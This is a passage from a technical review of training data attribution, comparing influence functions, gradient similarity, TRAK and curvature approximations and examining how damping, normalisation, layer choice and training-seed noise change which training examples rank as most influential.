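People who download a model usually have neither its checkpoints nor the procedure that produced it. Wei and colleagues argue that without the training run, nobody can measure how much an example contributed to the model, so the question has to become how sensitive the finished model is to that example, which can still be measured. They therefore use further training of the final model as their reference.

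They show that the gradient methods all approximate this reference. Treating the training loss near the final parameters as a sloping plane gives the gradient dot product, and treating it as a curved bowl gives the damped influence function. For a model that has not converged, their derivation adds a correction that the usual formula leaves out. In its simplified form, the correction replaces the training example's gradient at the final parameters with the example's gradient after some further training on the full data.

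Wei and colleagues found that the dot product matches further training less well as the further training gets longer, and the example shows the same decline. For the first seven steps, further training ranks A first, as the dot product does. From the eighth step, it ranks B first, as the undamped influence function does. Wei and colleagues also found that a damping of 0.01 matched further training better than 0.001, which fits the link between heavier damping and shorter training.

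A method whose formula includes a Hessian may still produce rankings that barely reflect curvature. Wei and colleagues found that DataInf, a fast variant of influence functions, gave nearly the same scores as the dot product, with cosine similarity typically above 0.95. DataInf inverts a separate matrix for each training example and averages the inverses. Each matrix differs from pure damping in only one direction, so the average can easily end up close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

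Further training is too slow for routine use because each removed example needs its own set of runs. Wei and colleagues tested 50 or 100 examples per data set and report that 10 or 20 runs per example would give most of the benefit of averaging.

### Retraining from scratch

Leave-one-out retraining, datamodels and Data Shapley do not approximate the learner, because they run the training procedure itself. In the two-parameter example, retraining gives the same scores as further training for the same number of steps, because the loss is quadratic and the difference between a run with extra weight on A and a run without it therefore does not depend on where the two runs start.

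That equivalence fails in a neural network. A small change early in training can alter the gradients at every later step, and nothing brings two diverging runs back together along directions of zero curvature. Bae and colleagues got the near-zero correlations between retraining and influence functions even though they started retraining from the original model's initial parameters. Retraining is the right reference for someone who plans to build a new model without certain data, but it is less suited to understanding an existing model, because much of the measured change may have little to do with the removed example.

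### Why the Hessian hardly changed the BERT rankings

Including the Hessian hardly changed the rankings that Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed for BERT, although later studies found near-zero correlations. The link between damping and training length suggests that the BERT scores may have behaved as if they were heavily damped, which could explain the difference.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used LiSSA, which approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient $g$ by repeating the update

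$$v\leftarrow g+\Bigl(I-\frac{H}{s}\Bigr)v$$

and dividing the result by $s$, a scaling factor that keeps the updates from diverging. Starting from $v=0$ and repeating $J$ times, the response in a direction with curvature $h$ is

$$\frac{1-(1-h/s)^J}{h}.$$

This is the formula for $J$ steps of gradient descent with a step size of $1/s$, so stopping early acts like extra damping of about $s/J$. Bae and colleagues cite an earlier proof that stopping LiSSA early adds implicit damping. In the two-parameter example, A stays first for 7 repetitions with a scaling factor of 20, and for about 370 with a factor of 1,000.

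Pezeshkpour and colleagues write that they used "a large scaling factor to aid convergence", but they don't report its value, the damping or the number of repetitions. If they used too few repetitions for the scale, their influence functions would have been close to gradient dot products. Some of their other results fit this explanation. When the queries were training examples, gradient cosine and relative influence (its counterpart with the Hessian) each ranked the query itself first 92.5% of the time on MNLI, and their rates on SST-2 differed by 0.1 percentage points.

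However, removing 500 MNLI examples chosen by relative influence lowered the predicted probability clearly more than removing 500 chosen by gradient cosine.

The choice of layers offers another explanation. Most of the BERT experiments used only the last linear layer. After fine-tuning on two labels, the hidden states entering this layer may lie mostly along the one direction that separates the labels. Nearly all the gradients would then point the same way or the opposite way, and the inverse Hessian would multiply almost every score for a query by the same number. The ranking would barely change, even with an exact inverse and no damping. This would not explain the close match between the last layer and the top five layers, which might arise because the last layer contributes most of the score in both.

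Differences in gradient length cannot be the whole explanation. They could keep the ranking stable for the dot product and influence functions, but the gradient cosine and relative influence divide out length and still agreed with each other.

Li and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 for both the FashionMNIST classifier and the small convolutional network. This damping may not be light. They describe their FashionMNIST inputs as "unit-normalized". If this means that each image vector has length one, the curvatures from the data sum to at most 0.9 across the classifier's 7,840 weights, excluding bias terms. At most about 90 directions could then have a curvature above 0.01, and the damping would outweigh the curvature in all the others.

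Even so, the rankings were nearly unrelated, which suggests that a few steep directions contributed a large part of the dot product. Something similar happens in the two-parameter example. A damping of 1 is ten times the flat parameter's curvature, but B still ranks first because the steep parameter has a curvature of 10.

A small experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for BERT. In a two-label model of the standard size, the last layer has only about 1,500 weights, few enough to invert its Hessian exactly. The experiment would compare the exact influence ranking with the dot-product ranking while raising the damping from near zero. If the rankings agree at every damping value, the geometry of the last layer is the reason. If they agree only under heavy damping, LiSSA's settings are the more likely cause. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report such a test, so both explanations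 remain hypotheses.

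## Gradient size, curvature estimates and other computing choices

The influence function formula uses exact gradients and an exact inverse Hessian. Implementations rescale gradients, compress them, approximate the Hessian or leave out layers. Two programs based on the same formula can therefore rank the same examples differently if they make different choices.

### Long gradients

Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (10, 30) and (2, 0). The gradient dot product ranks the first example higher (10 versus 2), while the gradient cosine ranks the second higher (1 versus 0.32). The first example has more effect on the query, but most of its gradient points in a different direction from the query's.

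In a classifier, long gradients come mainly from examples that the model gets wrong, because the last layer's gradient is the prediction error times the hidden state. Suppose a two-label model gives a correct label a probability of 0.99 and a mistaken label a probability of 0.01. The errors are 0.01 and 0.99, so if the hidden states are equally long, the mislabelled example's gradient is 99 times as long. The correctly labelled example would need a cosine with the query's gradient 99 times as large to match the mislabelled example's score. The mislabelled example therefore ranks near the top or bottom for almost every query, depending on the sign of its score, or near the top if examples are ranked by absolute score.

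Cosine similarity removes this advantage. Only the length of the training example's gradient affects the ranking, because the length of the query's gradient multiplies all of that query's scores by the same number.

But gradient length is also part of an example's effect. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the first example above lowers the query's loss by about 0.1, and a step on the second lowers it by 0.02. Someone looking for mislabelled data would want the first example ranked at the top. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested both measures by removing 500 examples from BERT's training data. Removing the examples chosen by dot product had a clearly larger effect than removing those chosen by cosine, which ignores gradient length, on MNLI but not on SST-2.

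An example's gradient length at the end of training is a poor measure of how much it influenced the model earlier. Once the model has fitted an example completely, its gradient is almost zero, even if fitting it changed the model a great deal.

### Two ways to normalise an influence function

Methods that use a Hessian $H$ can divide the score by different lengths. Relative influence (RelatIF) divides it by the length of $H^{-1}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the training example's gradient. This length is how far the parameters move when the example gains weight. TrackStar multiplies the training and query gradients by $H^{-1/2}$ and takes the cosine of the results, which divides by the length of $H^{-1/2}g_i$.

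These can give opposite rankings. Take the earlier model with curvatures 10 and 0.1, a query gradient of (1, 1), example A with gradient (2, 0.1) and example B with gradient (0.5, 0.5):

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 2.1 | 1.0 | A |
| Gradient cosine | 0.74 | 1.00 | B |
| Influence function | 1.2 | 5.05 | B |
| Relative influence | 1.18 | 1.01 | A |
| Cosine after multiplying by $H^{-1/2}$ | 0.53 | 1.00 | B |

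B's gradient is parallel to the query's, so both cosines give B the highest possible score. Relative influence ranks B second because it moves the parameters about five times as far as A does.

Normalising also favours short texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models and looked for the training sentences behind particular facts. They scaled all gradients to length one so that a few very large gradients would not dominate. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named an entity from the fact. They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

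Cosine similarity can favour short texts. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of the same length, these gradients are perpendicular to each other, and one points in the same direction as the query's gradient. The cosine is then $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a text of $n$ tokens, or 0.5 for four tokens and 0.1 for a hundred. The dot product is the same for both texts if the loss is a sum over tokens. If the loss is an average, the dot product falls as $1/n$ and favours short texts even more than the cosine does.

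Normalisation can also leave a method's measured accuracy unchanged, though the rankings may still differ. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, tested attribution on models that generate images by removing noise step by step. On a two-class set of photographs, the dot product and the cosine both scored an LDS of 0.05. TRAK scored 0.11, as did a version of relative influence that used TRAK's shortened gradients.

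### Estimating the inverse Hessian

LiSSA's repeated updates approach the exact product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, but often need thousands of steps. K-FAC and EK-FAC replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix and invert that directly, so extra computing time does not remove their error. They reach the simpler matrix in stages:

1. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. The dropped part vanishes when the model predicts every training example almost perfectly.
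2. The block-diagonal version ignores interactions between layers.
3. EK-FAC builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients arriving at its outputs. It then measures the curvature along each of the resulting directions.
4. K-FAC skips that measurement and multiplies the curvatures of the two small matrices, which is correct only if inputs and arriving gradients are independent.

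K-FAC can misestimate curvature because it averages the squared inputs and squared output gradients of a layer separately. Suppose a layer has a single weight. In half of the examples, its input is 2 and the gradient at its output is 0. In the other half, the input is 0 and the output gradient is 2. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is always zero, and so is its average square, which is used as the measure of curvature. K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages, 2 and 2, and estimates a curvature of 4.

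In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much error each stage added and how much it lowered LDS, using small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. To compute LDS, they retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. To measure error, they applied each approximate inverse to training gradients, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and checked how far the product was from the original gradient. The table divides the total error and the total drop in LDS among the stages for an eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the data.

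| Stage | Share of error (10 / 100 / 1,000 passes) | Share of LDS loss (10 / 100 / 1,000 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| GGN to block-diagonal | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% / 27% / 51% | -2% / 30% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

Better curvature approximations generally had higher LDS, but the size of the matrix error poorly predicts how much LDS falls. After 10 passes, dropping the network's own curvature caused 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the drop in LDS. The exception was EK-FAC's factorisation, which slightly raised LDS after 10 passes.

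In a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, however, the last stage barely changed the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues found Spearman correlations of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings. Damping may explain why this differs from Hong and colleagues' result, because it reduces the effect of errors in the smallest curvatures. Hong and colleagues used no damping (they discarded curvatures below 0.0001), while Sindlinger and colleagues used a damping value of 0.1.

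The two routes to the inverse Hessian can also be combined. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Hong et al., 2025) introduces ASTRA, which runs LiSSA-like updates but corrects each one with EK-FAC. Hong and colleagues report that it needs fewer iterations and improves attribution accuracy. If a flat direction has a true curvature of 0.1 and the scaling factor is 20, a plain update removes 0.5% of the remaining error, so removing 90% takes 460 updates. Even if EK-FAC wrongly estimates the curvature at 0.2, each corrected update halves the error, so four are enough.

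### The same curvature, applied three ways

Full gradients for millions of texts take up too much space, so even with a fixed curvature estimate, a program has to compress some gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three schemes. Query batching keeps the training gradients at full length and compresses each query's corrected gradient to a matrix of rank 32 per layer. The sketched scheme corrects each training gradient for curvature and then shortens it by random projection. The fused scheme does both in one multiplication.

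Their queries were pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They scored each training sentence by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence and on the faulty one. The sketched and fused rankings correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.97, but the query-batching rankings correlated with those two at only 0.20 to 0.75.

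Low-rank compression is the obvious explanation for the disagreement, but random projection could explain it just as well, since both of the schemes that agree use it and query batching does not. A layer's gradient on a ten-token sentence has rank ten at most before the curvature correction, so compression to rank 32 may lose little on queries this short. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately and used only 16 query pairs for each point of grammar. Subtracting two similar scores also magnifies small errors, so agreement on ordinary influence scores is probably higher.

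The disagreement had little effect on the top of the list. The researchers measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the grammatical feature in question, and query batching came within 6 percentage points of the best scheme.

The choice of curvature matrix mattered more, and the best choice depended on the task. K-FAC found the most relevant sentences for all four points of grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and the plain gradient cosine was consistently the weakest. K-FAC computes its matrix with words sampled from the model's predictions, while TrackStar uses the words in the text itself. TrackStar also mixes in a matrix built from the queries, to reduce the weight of directions that all the queries share, so adding queries to the batch can change the ranking for an existing one. Methods called TrackStar can also differ in their calculations. Sindlinger and colleagues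 left out the original's division by the optimiser's estimates of gradient size.

Damping mattered less. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the average share of relevant sentences in the top ten by 0.7 to 1.4 points, depending on the scheme. These averages do not show how much the order changed below the top ten, and two values are too few to show what much lighter or heavier damping would do.

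### What TRAK's shortcuts do to the order

TRAK uses three approximations: linearisation, random projection and a formula for the effect of leaving out a training example. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each. It compares two extreme cases, a query identical to the training example and one unrelated to it.

The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Linearisation adds an error as large as the influence itself, but it largely preserves the ranking of scores. In a simulated three-class problem, linearisation inflated the scores of identical pairs by roughly 60% to 80%, and inflating all scores by a similar factor changes their ranking little.

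Random projection does more harm because it shrinks the scores that matter faster than the rest. If it reduces $d$ entries to $k$, scores for identical pairs fall in proportion to $k/d$, but scores for unrelated pairs fall only in proportion to $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping 1% of the entries cuts scores for identical pairs to 1% of their original size and scores for unrelated pairs to 10%, so a ratio of 50 to 1 between them becomes 5 to 1.

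The reason lies in the matrix of TRAK scores between all $n$ training examples, which, without the weights for prediction error, is

$$P=\Phi(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}.$$

The score matrix is a projection matrix of rank $k$, so its diagonal entries sum to $k$, and the squares of all its entries also sum to $k$. An example's score with itself is therefore $k/n$ on average, while a typical score with another example is about $\sqrt{k}/n$. The ratio between them is about $\sqrt{k}$, so it shrinks when the gradients are projected to fewer dimensions.

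Tong and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of identical and unrelated pairs in the 200-parameter simulation. They divided the score that 95% of identical pairs exceed by the score that only 5% of unrelated pairs exceed. When this ratio is above 1, nearly all identical pairs score higher than nearly all unrelated ones.

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
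| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of the entries | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

This supports using TRAK to find the few most influential examples, but not to order the rest.

The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, and the percentages do not carry over to large networks. Zheng and colleagues kept 32,768 of 35.7 million entries, less than 0.1%, and TRAK's predictions were still well above chance. Real gradients may lie mostly in far fewer directions, which would make the projection less severe than it looks from the raw count.

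### Rescaling for models with many parameters

The diagonal entries of $P$ have a second use. An example's entry is its leverage, which measures how far the fit at that example depends on the example itself. Removing an example takes away its gradient and also its contribution to the curvature. The ordinary influence function ignores the second change, so it underestimates the effect. Dividing the score by one minus the leverage corrects this and gives a rescaled influence function:

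$$\mathrm{rescaled}(z_i,q)=\frac{\mathrm{influence}(z_i,q)}{1-\mathrm{leverage}(z_i)}.$$

The result is exact for ordinary linear regression. The correction is negligible when the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of parameters $d$, because leverage averages $d/n$. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the correction raises a typical score by 1%. With 5,000 parameters, it doubles a typical score and can change the ranking. If A has an influence of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1, and B has an influence of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5, their rescaled scores are 1.11 and 1.60, so B moves ahead of A.

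Park and colleagues include this denominator in their formula for logistic regression but omit it from TRAK because they found that it made little difference. This is consistent with the low leverage that TRAK's projection produces. With 4,096 entries and 50,000 examples, the average leverage is about 0.08. In a network with more parameters than examples, leverage can reach 1 without damping, and the formula then divides by zero. The damping value therefore determines how large the correction is.

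Rescaling moves examples with large curvature-corrected gradients up the ranking, whereas TrackStar's cosine normalisation moves them down.

### Leaving out layers

The dot product over a whole network is the sum of the dot products over its layers. If example A scores 5 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and example B scores 0 and 3, A ranks first over the whole network, with 6 against 3, but B ranks first on the second layer alone. If the formula includes a Hessian, leaving out layers also changes what the score estimates, because the calculation then holds those layers fixed while the others re-optimise.

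Using only the last layer of BERT gave nearly the same influence rankings as using the top five layers. This is weak evidence that the omissions in newer studies are harmless, because those studies leave out different parts of the model. Sindlinger and colleagues excluded the token embeddings and the output layer from their K-FAC estimate, and Schoenegger and Roth used only the small matrices that LoRA adds.

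### When an unjustified formula predicts better

Diffusion models learn to predict the noise $\epsilon$ added to an image. Their training loss is the squared distance between the prediction $\hat\epsilon$ and the true noise. In theory, TRAK should use the gradient of that loss, $2(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon)^{\top}\nabla\hat\epsilon$, but Zheng and colleagues found by chance that other functions worked better. One of them, the squared length of the prediction, has the gradient $2\hat\epsilon^{\top}\nabla\hat\epsilon$. This function does not include the true noise, and a model trained to minimise it would learn to predict zero noise.

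They called the modified method D-TRAK and tested how well it predicted the ordinary training loss of retrained models. Each method averaged its gradients over 10 or 100 noise levels.

| Data set | TRAK, 10 levels | D-TRAK, 10 levels | TRAK, 100 levels | D-TRAK, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
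| ArtBench-5 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

(The figures are LDS on held-out images. CIFAR-2 is a two-class part of CIFAR-10, and the ArtBench sets contain paintings in two and five styles.)

Retraining without the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest confirmed D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK. On CIFAR-2, the median similarity between the original generated images and the retrained model's versions fell to 0.88 after removing D-TRAK's top images and 0.94 after removing TRAK's.

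Zheng and colleagues suggest that the alternative functions retain more of the information in $\nabla\hat\epsilon$. In a further experiment consistent with this, they varied the weights on $\hat\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the correct loss, which weights them equally, gave the lowest LDS of all the mixtures. In a well-trained model the two vectors nearly cancel, and what remains may be mostly chance error. TRAK also gained more than D-TRAK from averaging over extra noise levels, as one would expect if its gradients were noisier. Zheng and colleagues do not claim a full explanation.

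In the original TRAK paper, gradients of the log-odds also predicted the loss better than gradients of the loss itself. For a single model, using the log-odds for the query's gradient doesn't change the query's ranking of training examples. The improvement therefore has to come from the training examples' gradients, because loss gradients shrink towards zero for every example that the model predicts confidently.

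A method's derivation is weak evidence that its ranking is better than another's, because it shows what the method would measure if its assumptions held, not which method predicts best when they fail. Better theory did help Hong and colleagues, whose closer approximations to the Hessian usually predicted retraining better, but they too needed thousands of retrained models to find that out. Not every arbitrary function worked for diffusion models. On CIFAR-2 with ten noise levels, using the largest entry of the predicted noise gave an LDS of 0.05, half of TRAK's score in the same comparison.

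## Randomness in training

Researchers usually test an attribution method by retraining the model, but two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. With a different seed, removing the same example can have a different effect, and a method that uses the new model's gradients can give the example a different score, so the method's influence ranking can change too.

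Suppose two training documents state the same fact, and the model learns it from whichever comes first. A method that scores documents by their effect at each training step gives the first document a high score and the second a score near zero. If a new seed swaps their order, the scores swap too. Leave-one-out influence would probably be mostly noise for both, because the model can still learn the fact from one document when the other is removed.

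### Rankings from repeated runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how repeatable each method's rankings are. They trained small networks to tell apart two handwritten digits (MNIST) or two handwritten letters (CoMNIST), with 800 to 1,000 training images each. They compared each method's rankings on pairs of models that differed only in their initial parameters or only in their data order. Each cell below gives the result for digits first, then letters.

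| Method | Spearman's rho, new initial parameters | Spearman's rho, new data order | Top-10% overlap, new initial parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 / <0.01 | 0.05 / <0.01 | 19% / 12% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 / <0.01 | 0.07 / <0.01 | 26% / 27% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 59% / 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 55% / 35% |
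| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 56% / 63% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 55% / 45% |

Leave-one-out rankings from two seeds had almost nothing in common, although many studies use this method as the reference for the others. The version of TracIn that uses every training step was more sensitive to data order than the version that uses only checkpoints, as the example of the two documents suggests.

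The result for influence functions may not be typical. K and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot. With light damping, the scores depend mostly on directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and these directions probably differ between training runs. In a later study with a different implementation, influence functions were about as stable as the gradient dot product.

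A ranking can be highly repeatable and still inaccurate. BM25's rankings are perfectly repeatable because they don't depend on the model. In K and Søgaard's experiments, the gradient dot product and cosine were among the least sensitive methods to the seed, but also among the worst at finding deliberately poisoned training examples. Averaging scores over several models improved the results, and averaged TracIn was the best at finding the poisoned examples on both data sets.

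### The size of the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of one training example can be distinguished from the differences between training runs. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, few enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image. For each condition, they trained ten models and kept the last five checkpoints of each, giving 50 sampled models, then repeated this with each training image left out in turn.

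A t-test then gave each pair a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least this large if the true average were zero. A high p-value means noise could easily explain the effect. The table gives averages over all pairs for a two-layer convolutional network.

| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
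| MNIST, initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, data order | 0.025 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Varying the initial parameters added more noise than varying the data order. Leave-one-out effects were also harder to distinguish from noise in larger models. When only the data order varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out on MNIST rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with a third layer, and to 0.786 with a vision transformer fine-tuned through LoRA. The gradient cosine was far more stable than the effect it was meant to estimate, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

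These p-values are better for comparing conditions than for deciding whether an example matters. In a calibrated test, examples with no effect would have an average p-value of 0.5, so averages near 0.7 suggest that this test overstates the noise. A likely reason is that the runs with and without an example share their starting points, so most of the variation from starting points cancels in the average effect. The test still includes that variation because it measures noise over all combinations of runs, including those with different starting points.

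Nguyen and colleagues also correlated the methods' average scores in one setting, which used MNIST and random initial parameters. Influence functions, the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine all correlated considerably with the effect of one extra training step on the example, after adjusting for opposite sign conventions. None of them correlated with leave-one-out. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods measure a small, local change to the model, while leave-one-out also measures changes that build up over a training run.

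This fits the earlier finding that the assumed training response can change a ranking completely. But the extra-step and gradient scores share noise because they come from the same trained models, whereas leave-one-out requires new models. The gradient scores would therefore agree more closely with the extra-step scores than with the leave-one-out scores, even if both targets were equally close to what the gradient methods estimate.

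### How noise lowers a correlation

A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 gives the size of the effect. Split each method's scores on one run into a stable part, which is the average over all seeds, and a part specific to that run. If the run-specific parts of two methods are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance between the scores, but they still increase each method's variance. The observed correlation is then

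$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the stable parts, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the repeatabilities, meaning each method's correlation with itself across two seeds. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the repeatabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, the observed correlation is $0.8\times\sqrt{0.15}=0.31$. Two methods that largely agree about the average effect would look only weakly related.

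K and Søgaard's figures imply an upper limit on how strongly some methods can correlate. On the digits, the linear correlation between runs with different initial parameters was 0.043 for leave-one-out and 0.782 for the gradient dot product. Even if the stable parts of the two methods' scores were identical, the methods would correlate at only 0.18 across independent runs, so a near-zero correlation between them would provide very little information about the gradient dot product.

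Noise explains much less of the disagreement between repeatable methods. The gradient cosine had a repeatability of 0.955, so noise would lower its correlation with the gradient dot product by only 14%. Rankings can also disagree without noise. In Li and colleagues' FashionMNIST experiment, the seed made no difference, but changing the training response lowered Kendall's tau to 0.04.

The formula is exact only for linear correlation with independent errors. It is also close for Spearman's rho when scores are normally distributed, but it does not work for Kendall's tau. In the example above, the tau between the two observed rankings would be 0.20, while putting tau values into the formula gives 0.15. Influence scores often include a few extreme values, which can make the formula less accurate.

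Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$ gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate is useless when the repeatabilities are close to zero. For leave-one-out and influence functions on the digits, the divisor is about 0.03. An observed correlation of 0.01 would become 0.32, and one of 0.04 would become an impossible 1.27.

Most comparisons run both methods on the same checkpoint, which breaks the assumption of independent errors. If the run-specific parts correlate at $c$, the formula gains a term:

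$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}+c\sqrt{(1-R_A)(1-R_B)}.$$

The observed correlation in the example rises from 0.31 to 0.61 with $c=0.5$, and to 0.90 with $c=1$, which is higher than the true correlation. Running the two methods on models trained with different seeds removes the shared part.

### Leave-one-out averaged over many seeds

The same reasoning gives the number of runs needed to make a noisy ranking repeatable. If one run has repeatability $R$, the average of $m$ runs has

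$$R_m=\frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}.$$

Based on the linear correlations K and Søgaard report for new initial parameters, leave-one-out would need about 90 training runs per removed example to reach a repeatability of 0.8 on the digits, and about 500 on the letters. The gradient dot product would need two or three models.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They trained 500 models with different seeds on the full data, then 500 more for each of four training examples, leaving that example out. For single models, the outputs predicted by differentiating through the training run were almost uncorrelated with the outputs after retraining. When both were averaged over seeds, the correlation approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but not broken.

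The experiment shows that averaging can recover a hidden effect, but it tested only one query and four removed examples, so it does not show how often this will happen. It also used differentiation through the whole training run, so it does not show that methods with cruder assumptions would do equally well.

Noise probably explains only part of Nguyen and colleagues' result. Given the single-run repeatabilities from K and Søgaard, leave-one-out scores from ten runs would have a repeatability of 0.07 to 0.31. A perfect estimator would then correlate with those scores at 0.27 to 0.56. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation, which suggests that the methods also estimate different things.

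Influence functions matched Bae and colleagues' restricted response much better than they matched retraining from scratch. Noise may also help explain this gap, because the restricted response starts from the trained model and so avoids the differences between separate training runs.

### Changes in the whole distribution

Averaging over training runs can miss important effects. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every run. Without example A in the training data, the probability is always 0.5. Without example B, it is 0.2 on half of the runs and 1.0 on the other half. Removing A lowers the average by 0.1, while removing B leaves the average at 0.6 but makes the probability vary widely between runs.

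Distributional attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models and measures how removing an example changes that distribution. One can score the change in the output's mean or variance, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. These are different behaviour measures, so they can produce different rankings even with unlimited retraining.

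Rankings of random subsets by mean and by variance overlapped by 8% for the concrete network and 11% for a network trained on MNIST, both close to chance. For the same two networks, the mean and Wasserstein rankings shared 47% and 54% of their top tenth.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report the total number of places by which the subsets move between two rankings. The maximum is 200, which implies 20 subsets, so the top tenth contains only two. Two random rankings of 20 items differ by 133 places on average. The mean and variance rankings differed by 130 places for concrete, which is close to random, and by 106 for MNIST, which indicates some agreement that the overlap at the top does not show. Variances take more runs to estimate than means, so some of this disagreement may be noise.

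Under the distributional view, influence functions also don't require a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the exact derivative through the training run approaches the influence function plus a component along directions of zero curvature when training settles into any local minimum. The proof requires a suitably shrinking learning rate and a training example whose gradient does not point along those directions. One can then train many models, shift each by its own influence estimate, and treat the results as approximate samples of the models that retraining without the example would produce.

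### One trained model or the training procedure

Two questions about the same training example are easy to confuse:

- How did this example affect the model that already exists?
- How would removing it affect the models that this training procedure tends to produce?

Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to estimate how training data affects one particular model, while datamodels and TRAK estimate the average effect over random training runs. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models through their training, notes that researchers often conflate the two. It also notes that data seen late in training has a larger influence. A document's late position helps explain one model's behaviour, but the effect of that position averages out over random data orders.

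Suppose removing example A raises the loss on a query by 3.0 in one model and lowers it by 1.0 in a second model trained with another seed. Removing example B raises the loss by 1.0 in the first model and 1.2 in the second. A ranks first for the first model, but B ranks first on average, with 1.1 against 1.0. The first model's ranking is the right one for investigating an error that model made, but the average is better for choosing data for the next training run, because nobody knows in advance what effect removing each example will have under a new seed.

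Averaging over seeds therefore helps with decisions about future training, such as which data to buy, remove or collect. It is unsuitable for explaining a particular deployed model because it discards effects specific to that model's training. Averaging out randomness in the attribution method itself, such as the choice of random projection, is safe for either purpose as long as the trained model stays the same.

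Averaging a method's scores over seeds does not correct a mistaken assumption about training. For example, if a method leaves out curvature, averaging over a hundred seeds does not remove the resulting error.

Fixing the seed is not always enough to measure how removing an example affects one particular model. With a fixed batch size, deleting an example moves later examples to different positions in the data order. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by giving the example a weight of zero instead of deleting it. The new run can still end far from the original unless the training procedure responds smoothly to changes in example weights, which MAGIC requires.

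Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two kinds of scores by using influence functions to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal should improve an image classifier. They chose a separate set for each seed using that seed's own model, and a single set using scores averaged over ten models. They then retrained with the same seeds. Both versions improved accuracy, but the averaged scores improved it more on average, even though each single-model set was matched to its retraining seed. This may be because removing 5,000 images changes training too much for the new run to stay close to the original.

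### Evidence from larger models

Few studies of language models repeat training with different seeds. Sindlinger and colleagues list as a limitation that they trained and attributed with only one seed, because using more would have taken too much compute. The available results for language models are more encouraging than those for small image classifiers, but the two sets of results are based on different measures.

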